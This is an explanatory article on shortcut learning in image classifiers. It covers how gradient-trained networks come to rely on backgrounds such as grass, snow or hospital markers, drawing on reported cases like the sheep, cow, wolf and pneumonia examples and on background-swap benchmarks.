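# Why image classifiers trained by gradient descent rely on the background: the sheep-on-a-beach failure

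## How an image classifier is trained, and what the sheep example says

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to get right answers by detecting something that merely accompanies what its designer wanted it to recognise. The standard example is an image classifier, a program that assigns a label to a photograph. Suppose that nearly all the sheep in the training photographs stand in green fields, and that nearly all the other photographs contain no grass. The classifier can then get almost every training label right by detecting green, but if it does so, it will label a sheep on a beach "no sheep". The example simplifies mistakes that real systems have made. *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep*, published in Nautilus, describes some of them.

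The classifier can make this mistake even if the program has no bugs, because training reduces a single number, the loss, and a rule that responds to grass can reduce it very well.

### Labels, scores and loss

An image classifier learns from photographs that people have already labelled, in this example as showing a sheep (1) or not (0). Crowd workers labelled ImageNet, a collection of more than a million web images in a thousand categories, according to Gould's *Introductory Lecture Notes on Deep Learning* (2026). In the sheep example, the label is a single digit for the whole picture, and it doesn't indicate where the sheep is or that the grass is irrelevant.

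To a computer, a colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue intensity. The network turns these numbers into a single score, z, by means of adjustable numbers called weights. In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Each x measures some property of the picture, each w is the weight on that property, and b is a constant. A deep network computes its x's from the pixels through many layers, each with its own weights, but its last step usually has this form. The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the score z into a probability. A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and the classifier labels the picture "sheep" if the probability is higher.

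A cue is any property of the input that helps predict the label, such as wool, the animal's outline or the green ground. The intended target is what the designer wants the classifier to recognise, in this case the animal.

The obvious way to measure how badly a network is doing would be to count its wrong answers. Grosse, in *Lecture 1, Part 3*, explains why this fails as a guide for training: a tiny change to a weight almost never flips an answer, so the count stays flat and gives no hint of which way to move. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss instead, which responds to how sure the network is:

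loss = −ln p for a photograph with a sheep, and −ln(1 − p) for one without

The penalty is close to zero when the network is confident and right, and 0.69 when it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5. In Grosse's example, the penalty is 4.6 when the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01, and 11.5 when that probability is 0.00001. The training loss is the average of these penalties over all the training examples.

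Theorists often write the same penalty in terms of the margin, m, which is z for a photograph with a sheep and −z for one without. The margin measures how strongly the score favours the correct label, and it is negative when the answer is wrong. In this form the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). A larger margin always means a lower loss, but each further increase lowers it by less.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the training loss by many small changes to the weights. At each step it takes a small random batch of photographs and moves every weight in the direction that most reduces the loss on that batch. For the weighted sum above, the calculation comes out very simply:

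new wⱼ = old wⱼ − η × (batch average of (p − t) × xⱼ)

Here t is the label, p − t is the size and direction of the network's error, and the learning rate η sets the length of the step.

In a simple example, a network has two ready-made inputs, one equal to 1 when there is grass and the other equal to 1 when there is a sheep. Both weights start at zero, there is no constant, and the batch is one photograph of a sheep on grass. The network gives a sheep probability of 0.5, so the error is −0.5, and with a learning rate of 0.1 both weights rise to 0.05. The score becomes 0.1, the probability rises to 0.525, and the loss on this photograph falls from 0.693 to 0.644. The two weights rise equally because both cues were present and the update does not depend on which one the designer intended. Real networks have to learn to detect sheep from pixels, whereas greenness is available almost directly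 in the pixel values, which is a large part of why they tend to learn the green rule first.

### A thousand photographs

If half of 1,000 training photographs show sheep, 95% of the sheep stand on grass, and 95% of the other photographs contain no grass, a classifier can label 950 photographs correctly using grass alone. Researchers who study shortcuts often build training sets with the same proportions. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) describes several, including Waterbirds, where 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land.

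Of the 500 photographs with grass, 475 show sheep. A rule that uses only green therefore does best by assigning sheep a probability of 0.95 when there is grass and, by the same reasoning, 0.05 when there is none. This rule is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often sheep appear.

| Photographs | Number | Rule's probability of "sheep" | Loss on each | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
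| Sheep on grass | 475 | 0.95 | 0.05 | right |
| Sheep elsewhere, such as on sand | 25 | 0.05 | 3.00 | wrong |
| No sheep, no grass | 475 | 0.05 | 0.05 | right |
| No sheep, grass | 25 | 0.95 | 3.00 | wrong |

The rule is right on 950 photographs out of 1,000. Its average loss is 0.95 × 0.051 + 0.05 × 2.996, or about 0.20, compared with 0.69 for guessing. It cuts the loss by about 70% without being able to detect a sheep, and it misses every sheep on a beach.

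The 950 photographs in which the background agrees with the label form the majority group, and the 50 in which it disagrees form the minority group. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) defines the two groups this way for cues in general. Average accuracy over all the photographs hides the difference between the groups. Worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and background the model handles worst, reveals the difference and is zero for the green rule.

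At these proportions, a rule that uses the animal can still reach a lower training loss than one that uses only green. The green-only rule can't get below 0.20. Making its answers more extreme, at 0.99 and 0.01, would raise the loss to 0.24, because the loss on the minority photographs would rise by more than it fell on the rest. A rule that uses the animal doesn't have this limit. The SGD formula also favours the animal. At the calibrated rule, the updates to the green weight cancel exactly when averaged over all 1,000 photographs, since 475 small errors in one direction balance 25 large ones in the other. The updates to the weight on an input that registers the animal don't cancel, and the next step would raise that weight.

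Experiments differ on whether real networks use that remaining push. *Complexity Matters* reports small networks trained on artificial strings of +1s and −1s, where an easy pattern agreed with the label in up to 99% of cases and a harder pattern always did. With an unlimited supply of fresh examples, the networks eventually learned the harder pattern perfectly. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), the simple cue was right 95% of the time, like the grass, and several complex cues were always right. Those networks used only the simple cue and stopped at 95% accuracy. Training therefore may not get the loss below the 0.20 floor, even when a better cue is available.

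If the correlation were perfect, all 500 sheep photographs would show grass and none of the other 500 would. If the green rule then gave a probability of 0.99 for grass and 0.01 otherwise, and an animal rule gave 0.99 for sheep and 0.01 otherwise, the two would give the same probability for every photograph in the collection. They would have the same training loss, 0.010, and no calculation on their outputs for these photographs could tell them apart. If both rules gave 0.999 and 0.001 instead, both losses would fall to 0.001.

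Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) describe the general case in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose*. The possible images form a grid, with one cue varying along the rows and another along the columns, and the network is trained only on the diagonal, where the cues always match. Some settings of the weights classify by the row cue and others by the column cue. No setting belongs to both groups, but every setting in either group classifies all the training images correctly. The groups differ on the images off the diagonal, which in the sheep case are a sheep on sand and an empty meadow. On a balanced two-by-two grid labelled by animal, a rule that uses only the color green classifies exactly half the images correctly.

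### Why the usual test misses it

To check that a network hasn't merely memorised its training examples, engineers routinely split the collection at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. This is an in-distribution test because the test examples, though new, come from the same source and were collected in the same way. A random split also copies the link between grass and sheep into the test set. If the correlation is perfect, a rule that detects green and a rule that detects the animal will both classify all 200 photographs in a held-out set correctly.

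With the 95% collection, the green rule would score about 190 out of 200. An average of 95% looks respectable, and a designer could easily blame the ten errors on awkward photographs. Only someone who sorted the errors by background would notice that they include every sheep off the grass.

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) showed this in trained networks in *Beyond Distribution Shift*. They stacked two small pictures into one image. The bottom picture, a coat or a dress, was the intended target, and the top picture was a second cue that matched the label perfectly. They trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, then tested it on held-out images of the same kind and on images with the top half blanked out. When the top half held a handwritten 0 or 1, accuracy was 99.95% on the held-out images and 50.75% with the top blanked out, which is about chance. When the top half held an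 aeroplane or a car, which is harder to recognise than a coat or a dress, accuracy was 99.12% on the held-out images and 98.95% with the top blanked out.

Anyone choosing between these two networks by held-out accuracy would have picked the one that ignored the clothes. Blanking half of an image barely affected the network trained with aeroplanes and cars, so the unfamiliarity of a half-blank image is unlikely to have caused the collapse on its own.

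An out-of-distribution test, one whose examples differ systematically from the training examples, exposed the difference. Testing on sheep on sand would do the same. However, the test has to change the cue the classifier may be relying on. A test set of darker photographs, still with every sheep on grass, would also be out-of-distribution, and the green rule might well pass it.

### Rules inside rules

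*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules into nested classes by which of these tests they pass. The outermost class contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "sheep if any pixel is white". The next class contains the rules that fit the training data, including one that has memorised the 1,000 photographs and fails on new ones. A smaller class contains the rules that also pass an in-distribution test, including both the green rule and the animal rule. The innermost class contains the intended rule, which keeps working when the conditions change. A shortcut is a rule that passes the in-distribution test but fails out of distribution because it uses an unintended cue.

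"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a simpler example than the sheep, in which a small fully connected network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have separated them by at least three features: shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. It learned to use position. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved.

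*Shortcuts*, a popular account of the work in The Gradient, says that shape and position are both valid solutions under the training set-up, so there is no reason to expect a network to prefer one of them. The images do allow both solutions, but the claim about networks is too strong, because the rest of the set-up determines which one a network learns. The same researchers' longer paper says that the design of a convolutional network would have kept it from using position, because it applies the same small filters all over the picture.

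When the scheme is applied to sheep, people decide which rule counts as intended. Geirhos and colleagues say this boundary is "in the eye of the beholder", and they add that nobody can write down the intended rule for a complex problem, which is why people turn to learning from examples. The scheme's classes are also clearly separated only when the correlation is perfect. With 95% agreement, the green rule gets 50 training photographs wrong, so it fits the training data only if high average accuracy is enough.

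There is no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three in use. The first, used by Geirhos and colleagues, is based on test results. The second defines a shortcut as a cue whose link with the label is not causal and may therefore break. The third defines it as a cue that small adversarial changes to the input can overturn. Grass meets the first two definitions. It is a doubtful case under the third, because turning a meadow into a beach means changing a large part of the picture.

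Li and colleagues propose a measure of shortcut bias that compares pairs of photographs. Some pairs have the same animal content and different backgrounds, and others have the same background and different animal content. The measure is based on whether the model's answers for each pair agree or differ as the true labels do. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pure green rule has a bias of 1 and the animal rule has a bias of 0. The measure requires minority photographs. The perfectly correlated collection has no such pairs, so the bias cannot be computed from the training set.

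### What "easy" can mean

A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but not in the cases the designer cares about. It does not always produce a shortcut. Murali and colleagues describe a classifier trained to tell odd digits from even ones, using images in which every even digit has a composite number printed in the corner and every odd digit has a prime. The corner number predicts the label perfectly, but telling primes from composites is harder than reading the digit, so the network does not learn to use it. On their account, a spurious cue does harm only when it is easier to learn than the intended one. Most explanations of the sheep failure are similar, so they depend on what "easier" means, and Qiu and colleagues found "drastically different notions" of it in the literature.

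One possible reason a network relies on grass is that grass produces a strong signal in the pixels. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how readily a model can extract it from the input. In the thousand photographs, grass has a predictivity of 95% and the animal 100%, so predictivity cannot explain why a network would rely on grass instead of the animal. In some of the paper's experiments, each image contains a circle and a square whose colours both carry information about the label, and one shape is larger than the other. The larger shape's colour is no more complicated to read, but the shape fills more of the image, as a meadow usually does compared with a sheep.

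A second possible meaning of "easy" is that the function to be learned is simple. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, a single threshold on the simple cue separates the two classes, while the values of each complex cue fall into seven bands that alternate between the classes. Scimeca and colleagues measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of a rule, which they can only estimate. Simplicity bias refers to this sense of ease: it is the tendency of training to settle on simple functions when more complex ones fit equally well.

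An easy cue may instead be one that a network learns early. Qiu and colleagues measure a cue's complexity by how long gradient-based training takes to learn it. This differs from size, because two types of their artificial patterns can use the same number of inputs, but training time grows exponentially with that number for one type and only polynomially for the other. Lim and colleagues calculate how fast each component of the answer converges in an idealised network. Murali and colleagues count how many layers a network needs before its answer settles. The average was 2.2 layers for the handwritten digits, 3.9 for the coats and dresses, and 6.8 for the aeroplanes and cars, which is the order one would expect from their stacked pictures.

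This last sense can make the explanation circular. If "easy" means "learned first", then "the network learned grass first because grass was easy" explains nothing. The claim is informative only if someone measures the difficulty of each cue separately, before the two compete, as Murali and colleagues did with their component pictures.

How easy a feature is to learn also depends on the network. In another of Murali and colleagues' examples, a white patch sits in the left or right corner of the image depending on the label. A network that is sensitive to location learns to use the patch and then fails when it moves, while a network that ignores the position of each piece of the image cannot use it. Geirhos and colleagues name four things that together determine which solutions are easy to learn: the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation method, which includes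 SGD.

A green meadow is probably easy in all of these senses. It fills much of the frame, a rough average of colour values is enough to detect it, and a network can learn it early in training. The sheep example therefore fits all the explanations about equally well. To choose between them, researchers have had to build artificial cues that are easy in one sense and hard in another.

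## Reported failures: sheep, cows, wolves and tanks

Janelle Shane, an optics researcher, published the best-known report of the sheep mistake in March 2018 on AI Weirdness, her blog about the odd output of neural networks. She gave photographs of green, treeless landscapes to Microsoft Azure's computer vision service, which returns a caption and a list of tags for each picture. The service reported sheep, although the pictures contained none. Shane enlarged one picture and checked every speck to make sure. In another case, she knew there were sheep nearby but outside the frame. By her account, the service made the same mistake with every landscape of this type. It also tagged one picture "rainbow", and she guessed that wet weather alone had triggered the tag.

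Shane also asked her followers on Twitter for pictures of sheep away from their usual fields. Lexica (2018) used her question, *Does anyone have a picture of sheep in a really unusual place?*, as the title of a post on the discussion site MetaFilter. Sheep indoors were labelled as cats, sheep in someone's arms or on a leash as dogs, sheep in cars as dogs or cats, and sheep painted orange as flowers. Sheep in water could be labelled as birds or polar bears.

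The answers in AI Weirdness come from two captioning programs, Azure and NeuralTalk2. Shane mostly used NeuralTalk2 for the Twitter thread, but she doesn't say which program gave each answer. The sheep on empty hills are Azure's, while many of the cats, dogs and polar bears are probably NeuralTalk2's. A rule based on green predicts both kinds of error in the same system, and her post doesn't establish that either program made both.

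One commenter under Lexica's post tested Azure on a sheep away from a meadow, using a painting of Jesus holding a lamb. Azure captioned it "a man talking on a cell phone", with a confidence of 0.47, and gave no animal tags. But a painting differs from a photograph in many ways, so the missing grass may not be why Azure missed the lamb.

Most of the wrong answers in the thread named other furry animals, which also suggests that the programs were detecting more than grass. Shane's explanation was that they labelled fur with a lot of green around it "sheep" and fur with the shapes of a kitchen "cat".

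Shane came closer to a controlled test in July 2021, in AI Weirdness' *The art of asking nicely*. Azure had captioned a photograph "a herd of sheep grazing on a lush green hillside". She edited out all the sheep and left the rest of the picture the same. The caption didn't change, so Azure could produce it without the animals. The comparison doesn't show whether the colour, the slope or something else in the scene was responsible, and it covers only one photograph.

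### The cows on the beach

The beach comes from a different report about cows, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). The paper opens with three photographs, each with the five labels that Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, gave the highest confidence.

| Photograph | Labels for an animal | Labels for the setting | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on a pasture | "cow" (0.99), "mammal" (0.98) | "grass" and "pasture" (both 0.99) | "no person" (0.98) |
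| Cow by the sea, first picture | none | "water" (0.98); "beach", "seashore" and "outdoors" (all 0.97) | "no person" (0.99) |
| Cow by the sea, second picture | "mammal" (0.96) | "beach" and "water" (both 0.94) | "no person" (0.97), "two" (0.94) |

Beery and colleagues describe the cow in the first seaside picture as not detected and the one in the second as poorly classified, but the list shows only that "cow" was not among the top five labels. For the first picture, even a "cow" label with a confidence of 0.96 would not have appeared. For the second, Clarifai returned "mammal" with high confidence, so it had detected some sign of an animal without a pasture. The photographs may also differ in the size and pose of the cows, as well as in the background. Beery and colleagues use the photographs as an anecdote to introduce their own measurements, in which error rates roughly doubled when fixed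 wildlife cameras were in places absent from the training data.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a sheep on a beach. The popular version seems to combine Shane's sheep with the Clarifai cows. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues described both failures together, with a network that fails to classify a cow on a beach and one that might label an empty hill a "herd of grazing sheep".

A year earlier, *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) had described a similar failure with cows and camels. In its imagined training set, most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The trained network fails on cows on sandy beaches, and its designers then realise that it has been classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. The paper introduces this as a thought experiment, although the passage reads like an account of a real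 one, and it reports no such test on photographs. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also presents the example as hypothetical, introducing it with the word "Suppose".

The reports about Azure and Clarifai show that working commercial systems made errors of this kind, but not how often. Shane asked for strange photographs, Beery and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate a point, and neither report counts the unusual pictures that the systems labelled correctly. The systems also date from 2018 to 2021, so we can't infer from their errors how today's labellers behave.

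The cause is uncertain too, because neither Shane nor Beery and colleagues had the photographs used to train these services, so they couldn't count how many of the sheep or cows in them stood on grass. The part of a captioning program that composes sentences may also have learned that "a herd of sheep" often goes with "a lush green hillside". This can't easily explain all of Azure's errors, since the service also returned "sheep" as a separate tag.

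### A classifier made to fail

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) knew what their classifier in *Why Should I Trust You?* had learned from, because they had chosen the photographs to make it fail. They picked 20 pictures of wolves and huskies by hand so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum followed by the logistic function, on features from an early layer of Inception, a Google network already trained on other images. Early layers mostly detect simple properties such as edges and colours, so these features probably gave the classifier much more information about snow than about the shape of a wolf.

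On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

The experiment tested whether people would notice. Ribeiro and colleagues had developed LIME, a method for explaining a single answer from a classifier. LIME greys out patches of a picture in many random combinations, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The patches with the largest weights influenced the answer most.

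The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten of the classifier's answers. Eight were right, but the classifier had called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators judged which students had mentioned snow or the background.

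| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study had no comparison group that looked twice without explanations, so the second look itself may account for some of the change. Before seeing the explanations, more than half of these trained students didn't mention the background, even though both errors they were shown pointed to it.

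People have since retold the study as an accident. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by Gwern Branwen, quotes a 2017 article by Evgeniy Nikolaychuk about a network that was meant to learn to tell dogs from wolves but "obviously" learned incorrectly, from grass and snow. But Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that they had trained "this bad classifier intentionally". Their result shows that a classifier can use snow when snow separates the training pictures perfectly, but it isn't evidence that this happens in collections nobody has arranged.

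### The tank story

Gwern's main subject is an older story that probably never happened. In a common version, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network gets every photograph right, including ones held back from training, but does no better than chance on photographs taken later. Someone then notices that all the original pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, still gives this as the classic example of a spurious correlation, though it begins the story with "Legend has it".

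Gwern collected versions of the tank story going back to 1992 and found no original source for any of them. Any citations they include lead to other retellings.

The versions also contradict each other. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and Stuart Dreyfus wrote in 1992 that the tanks were photographed in sunshine, but in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 version it was cloudy. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, attributed the difference in 2011 to how two rolls of film had been developed, and Blay Whitby's 2012 textbook attributes it to morning and afternoon shadows. In other versions the network has to tell American tanks from Russian ones. One person remembered hearing the story told about pigeons in 1984.

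*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also points out that the versions don't all describe the same fault. In some, the network fails on photographs the researchers had held back, which suggests it had memorised its training pictures. A network that had learned to recognise the weather would pass that test and fail only on photographs taken under different conditions.

The tank story probably began with a question from the audience at a talk. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky about a talk he had attended in Los Angeles some fifty years earlier, on a network that detected tanks. Fredkin had said at the talk that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. His account doesn't mention anyone checking whether he was right.

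Gwern connects this talk with a real project. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall worked at Philco-Ford on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A 1962 report from the project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the image, which would have made Fredkin's shortcut hard to use. Gwern suggests that people who heard about Fredkin's question repeated it as a finding, and that the researchers published no further results that might have corrected them.

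The link to Kanal and Randall is a guess, since Fredkin doesn't name the speaker in his email. After decades of retelling, nobody has produced a paper, a report or a witness to the failure itself, so the story shouldn't count as evidence that such failures occur.

Gwern goes further and argues that shortcuts like this are not a particularly common or serious problem in practice. If they were common, Gwern argues, people would have plenty of real examples and wouldn't need to repeat this one. Engineers also now routinely vary the brightness and colour of training pictures at random, and usually start from a network already trained on a large and varied collection. This second point is more convincing for brightness than for grass, because a darkened picture of a meadow still shows a meadow. The essay also mentions a network that may have recognised aeroplanes by the sky behind them.

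### Hospitals and tumours

Medical imaging provides better-documented cases. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays, using the cross-entropy loss and a common variant of SGD. They had 158,323 X-rays from three US hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. A network trained on a mix of Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays could therefore use the hospital as a cue for pneumonia, just as a network can use grass as a cue for an animal.

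They measured each network's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

Much of the 0.931 could have come from recognising the hospital. Sorting the same test X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on one hospital at a time, so that this cue could not help, the AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

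They then tested the explanation by assembling training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two hospitals. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in the training collection | AUC on new X-rays from the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

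The network scored much higher on familiar hospitals when the hospital predicted the disease, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. This is much stronger evidence about the cause than the photographs of sheep and cows. But the Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, and the confidence intervals around 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that the shortcut inflated the score on familiar hospitals than that it made the network worse elsewhere. In the earlier comparison, the network trained on both hospitals had a higher AUC in Indiana than networks trained on either one alone, although those intervals overlap too.

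Zech and colleagues trained one network to detect pneumonia and another to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. The hospital network was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. The hospital network's accuracy shows that this cue was available to the pneumonia network. The evidence that pneumonia networks used it comes from the collections with altered pneumonia rates. Retellings often merge the two networks. For example, Geirhos and colleagues write that the pneumonia model had learned to identify hospital systems with near-perfect accuracy.

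Some of the cues were much harder for people to spot than grass. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai X-rays came from the emergency department or the inpatient wards without error. The researchers found out why only after they looked through the images by hand. The emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital had stored the emergency department's X-rays with black and white reversed.

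In a 2026 study, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues at the University of Warwick examined programs that predict a tumour's genetic features from microscope images, using more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer. According to Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"*, a program meant to detect BRAF gene mutations may instead learn to detect microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair that often accompanies those mutations. This unintended cue is a property of the tumour itself, so cutting away the background would not remove it.

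The Warwick researchers checked for such shortcuts by testing the programs within groups of patients who shared the suspected cue, such as those whose tumours had microsatellite instability, and accuracy fell substantially. They also compared the programs with a much simpler predictor, the tumour grade that pathologists already assign. For some tasks the grade alone was about 75% accurate, and the programs were just over 80% accurate.

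## How much trained models depend on the background

Researchers measure how often trained classifiers make mistakes like Azure's and Clarifai's by changing the backgrounds of many objects and counting the extra errors. Most of the models in the tests below use both the object and the background, but usually rely much more on the object.

### Wildlife cameras at new sites

Beery and colleagues used pictures from wildlife cameras triggered by heat or movement. A fixed camera records almost the same background in every picture, and each site has its own mix of species. A network can therefore lower its training loss by learning which animals appear at which site, much as the pneumonia networks could use the hospital.

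The pictures showed 15 kinds of animal at 20 sites in the American Southwest. Beery and colleagues trained an Inception network on pictures taken by cameras at ten of the sites on even-numbered days. They tested it on pictures taken at the same sites on odd-numbered days, and on pictures from nine other sites. They then repeated the experiment with every picture cropped to a box around the animal.

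| Input | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19% | 41% |
| Box around the animal | 8% | 20% |

Cropping removed only about half of the extra errors at new sites, cutting the difference from 22 percentage points to 11, which suggests that the background didn't cause all of them. Even with cropped images, the error rate at new sites was more than double the rate at familiar ones. Part of the remaining difference may come from the strip of background that a box leaves around the animal. But new sites also differ in lighting, camera type and the angle and distance of the animals. The mix of species was similar overall at the familiar and new sites, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

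Even the half that cropping removed doesn't measure the background's effect alone. Cropping also enlarges the animal and eliminates the need to locate it, which is why the error fell at familiar sites too.

### Swapping backgrounds in ImageNet-9

Keeping an object and replacing only its surroundings can separate the effect of the background from everything else that changes between two places. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this with ImageNet photographs in *Noise or Signal*. Unlike in Waterbirds, where the makers deliberately added a correlation, any link between object and background in these photographs came from ordinary picture-taking. The researchers grouped the photographs into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) to form ImageNet-9, then made seven altered versions of it.

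| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | black rectangle in its place | unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | rectangle tiled with nearby background in its place | unchanged |
| No-FG | blacked out along its outline | unchanged |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from another picture of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from a picture of a random class |
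| Mixed-Next | unchanged | from a picture of the next class in a fixed order |

The most informative comparison is between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, because both use objects cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds, and the rough edges this leaves can cause mistakes on their own. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, classified 96.2% of the original pictures correctly but only 82.3% of the Mixed-Same pictures, although the backgrounds in both came from the right class. On Mixed-Rand, where the background carries no information about the label, it classified 76.3% correctly. The six-point drop from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand is the effect of the background's class.

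This gap ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 points across five networks trained on ImageNet, and from 12.6 to 22.0 points across five that Xiao and colleagues trained on only the nine broad classes. The nine-class networks also correctly classified 42% to 46% of the Only-BG-T pictures, in which the object is missing, compared with 12% to 21% for the ImageNet-trained networks and 11% for guessing. Xiao and colleagues checked whether ImageNet's finer classes or its larger number of pictures explained the difference, and found no evidence for either.

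A classifier that relied entirely on the background would score about 11% on Mixed-Rand, because a random background belongs to the right class one time in nine. The weakest of the ten networks scored 54%, so although all ten used the background, none relied on it alone as the pure green rule does.

*Noise or Signal* also reports a worst-case test. For each object, Xiao and colleagues searched a collection of backgrounds for one that would make the network answer with the background's class instead of the object's. They found at least one for 87.5% of the objects. Because a single such background is enough for an object to count as vulnerable, this figure is not the network's error rate on pictures with unusual backgrounds.

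Some backgrounds mislead classifiers far more than others. The most misleading insect background caused a ResNet-50 to classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects, while most insect backgrounds rarely had this effect. So a network can have respectable average accuracy on mismatched pictures and still fail regularly in one kind of scene.

Xiao and colleagues also estimated how often a network needs the background to classify a picture correctly. The network classified about 35% of the test pictures correctly in the original but incorrectly after the background changed. This figure probably overstates the need, because each object appeared on only one random background, which might have been a harmful one, and the pasting itself causes errors.

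More accurate networks used backgrounds more but lost less accuracy when the background was wrong. Among the networks trained on the nine classes, the least accurate on the original pictures scored 41.5% on backgrounds alone and had a gap of 22.0 points, while the most accurate scored 45.7% on backgrounds alone and had a gap of 13.0 points. A network can therefore extract more information from the background while depending on it less, provided it also gets better at recognising the object.

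### Objects on less and less related backgrounds

ImageNet-9 has only two kinds of background, matching and not matching. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, wanted to know what happens in between, so they needed a scale for how unrelated an object and a background are. They took it from the classifiers themselves. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each class, and two classes with similar rows respond to similar properties of the picture. The distance between classes i and j is

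D = 1 − cos(uᵢ, uⱼ)

where uᵢ and uⱼ are the two rows and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. Bersch and colleagues averaged this distance, after putting it on a common scale, over ten classifiers. On the resulting scale, the nearest neighbours of "hen" are other birds, and those of "holster" are weapons.

They then removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and used software to fill the holes with plausible scenery. A person supervised each removal and rejected pictures in which traces of the object remained. This is better than covering the object with a black rectangle or outline, whose shape can reveal what it was. They pasted objects from 918 classes into 260 of the empty scenes, ordering the classes by their distance from the class of the removed object. This produced 953,862 pictures. The whole collection is called ImageNet-OOC1k.

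Bersch and colleagues ran 35 existing models on these pictures, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and one version of CLIP, a model that learns from photographs paired with captions. Accuracy fell with distance in every model. The drop from the 25 nearest classes to the 25 furthest ranged from 9 to 19 percentage points and averaged 14.5. Although the study is recent, its newest models come from papers published in 2023.

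They also tested objects and backgrounds separately. Six representative models were 12 to 16 percentage points less accurate when the objects appeared on plain black, white or noise backgrounds than in the original photographs. When the object was removed and only the background remained, the same models still named the object's exact class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among a thousand classes. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the correct one, roughly nine times as many as expected by chance. A picture of the sea, for example, still suggests a sea creature after the fish has been removed. Such associations help the models classify ordinary photographs but mislead them when an object has been pasted onto an unrelated background.

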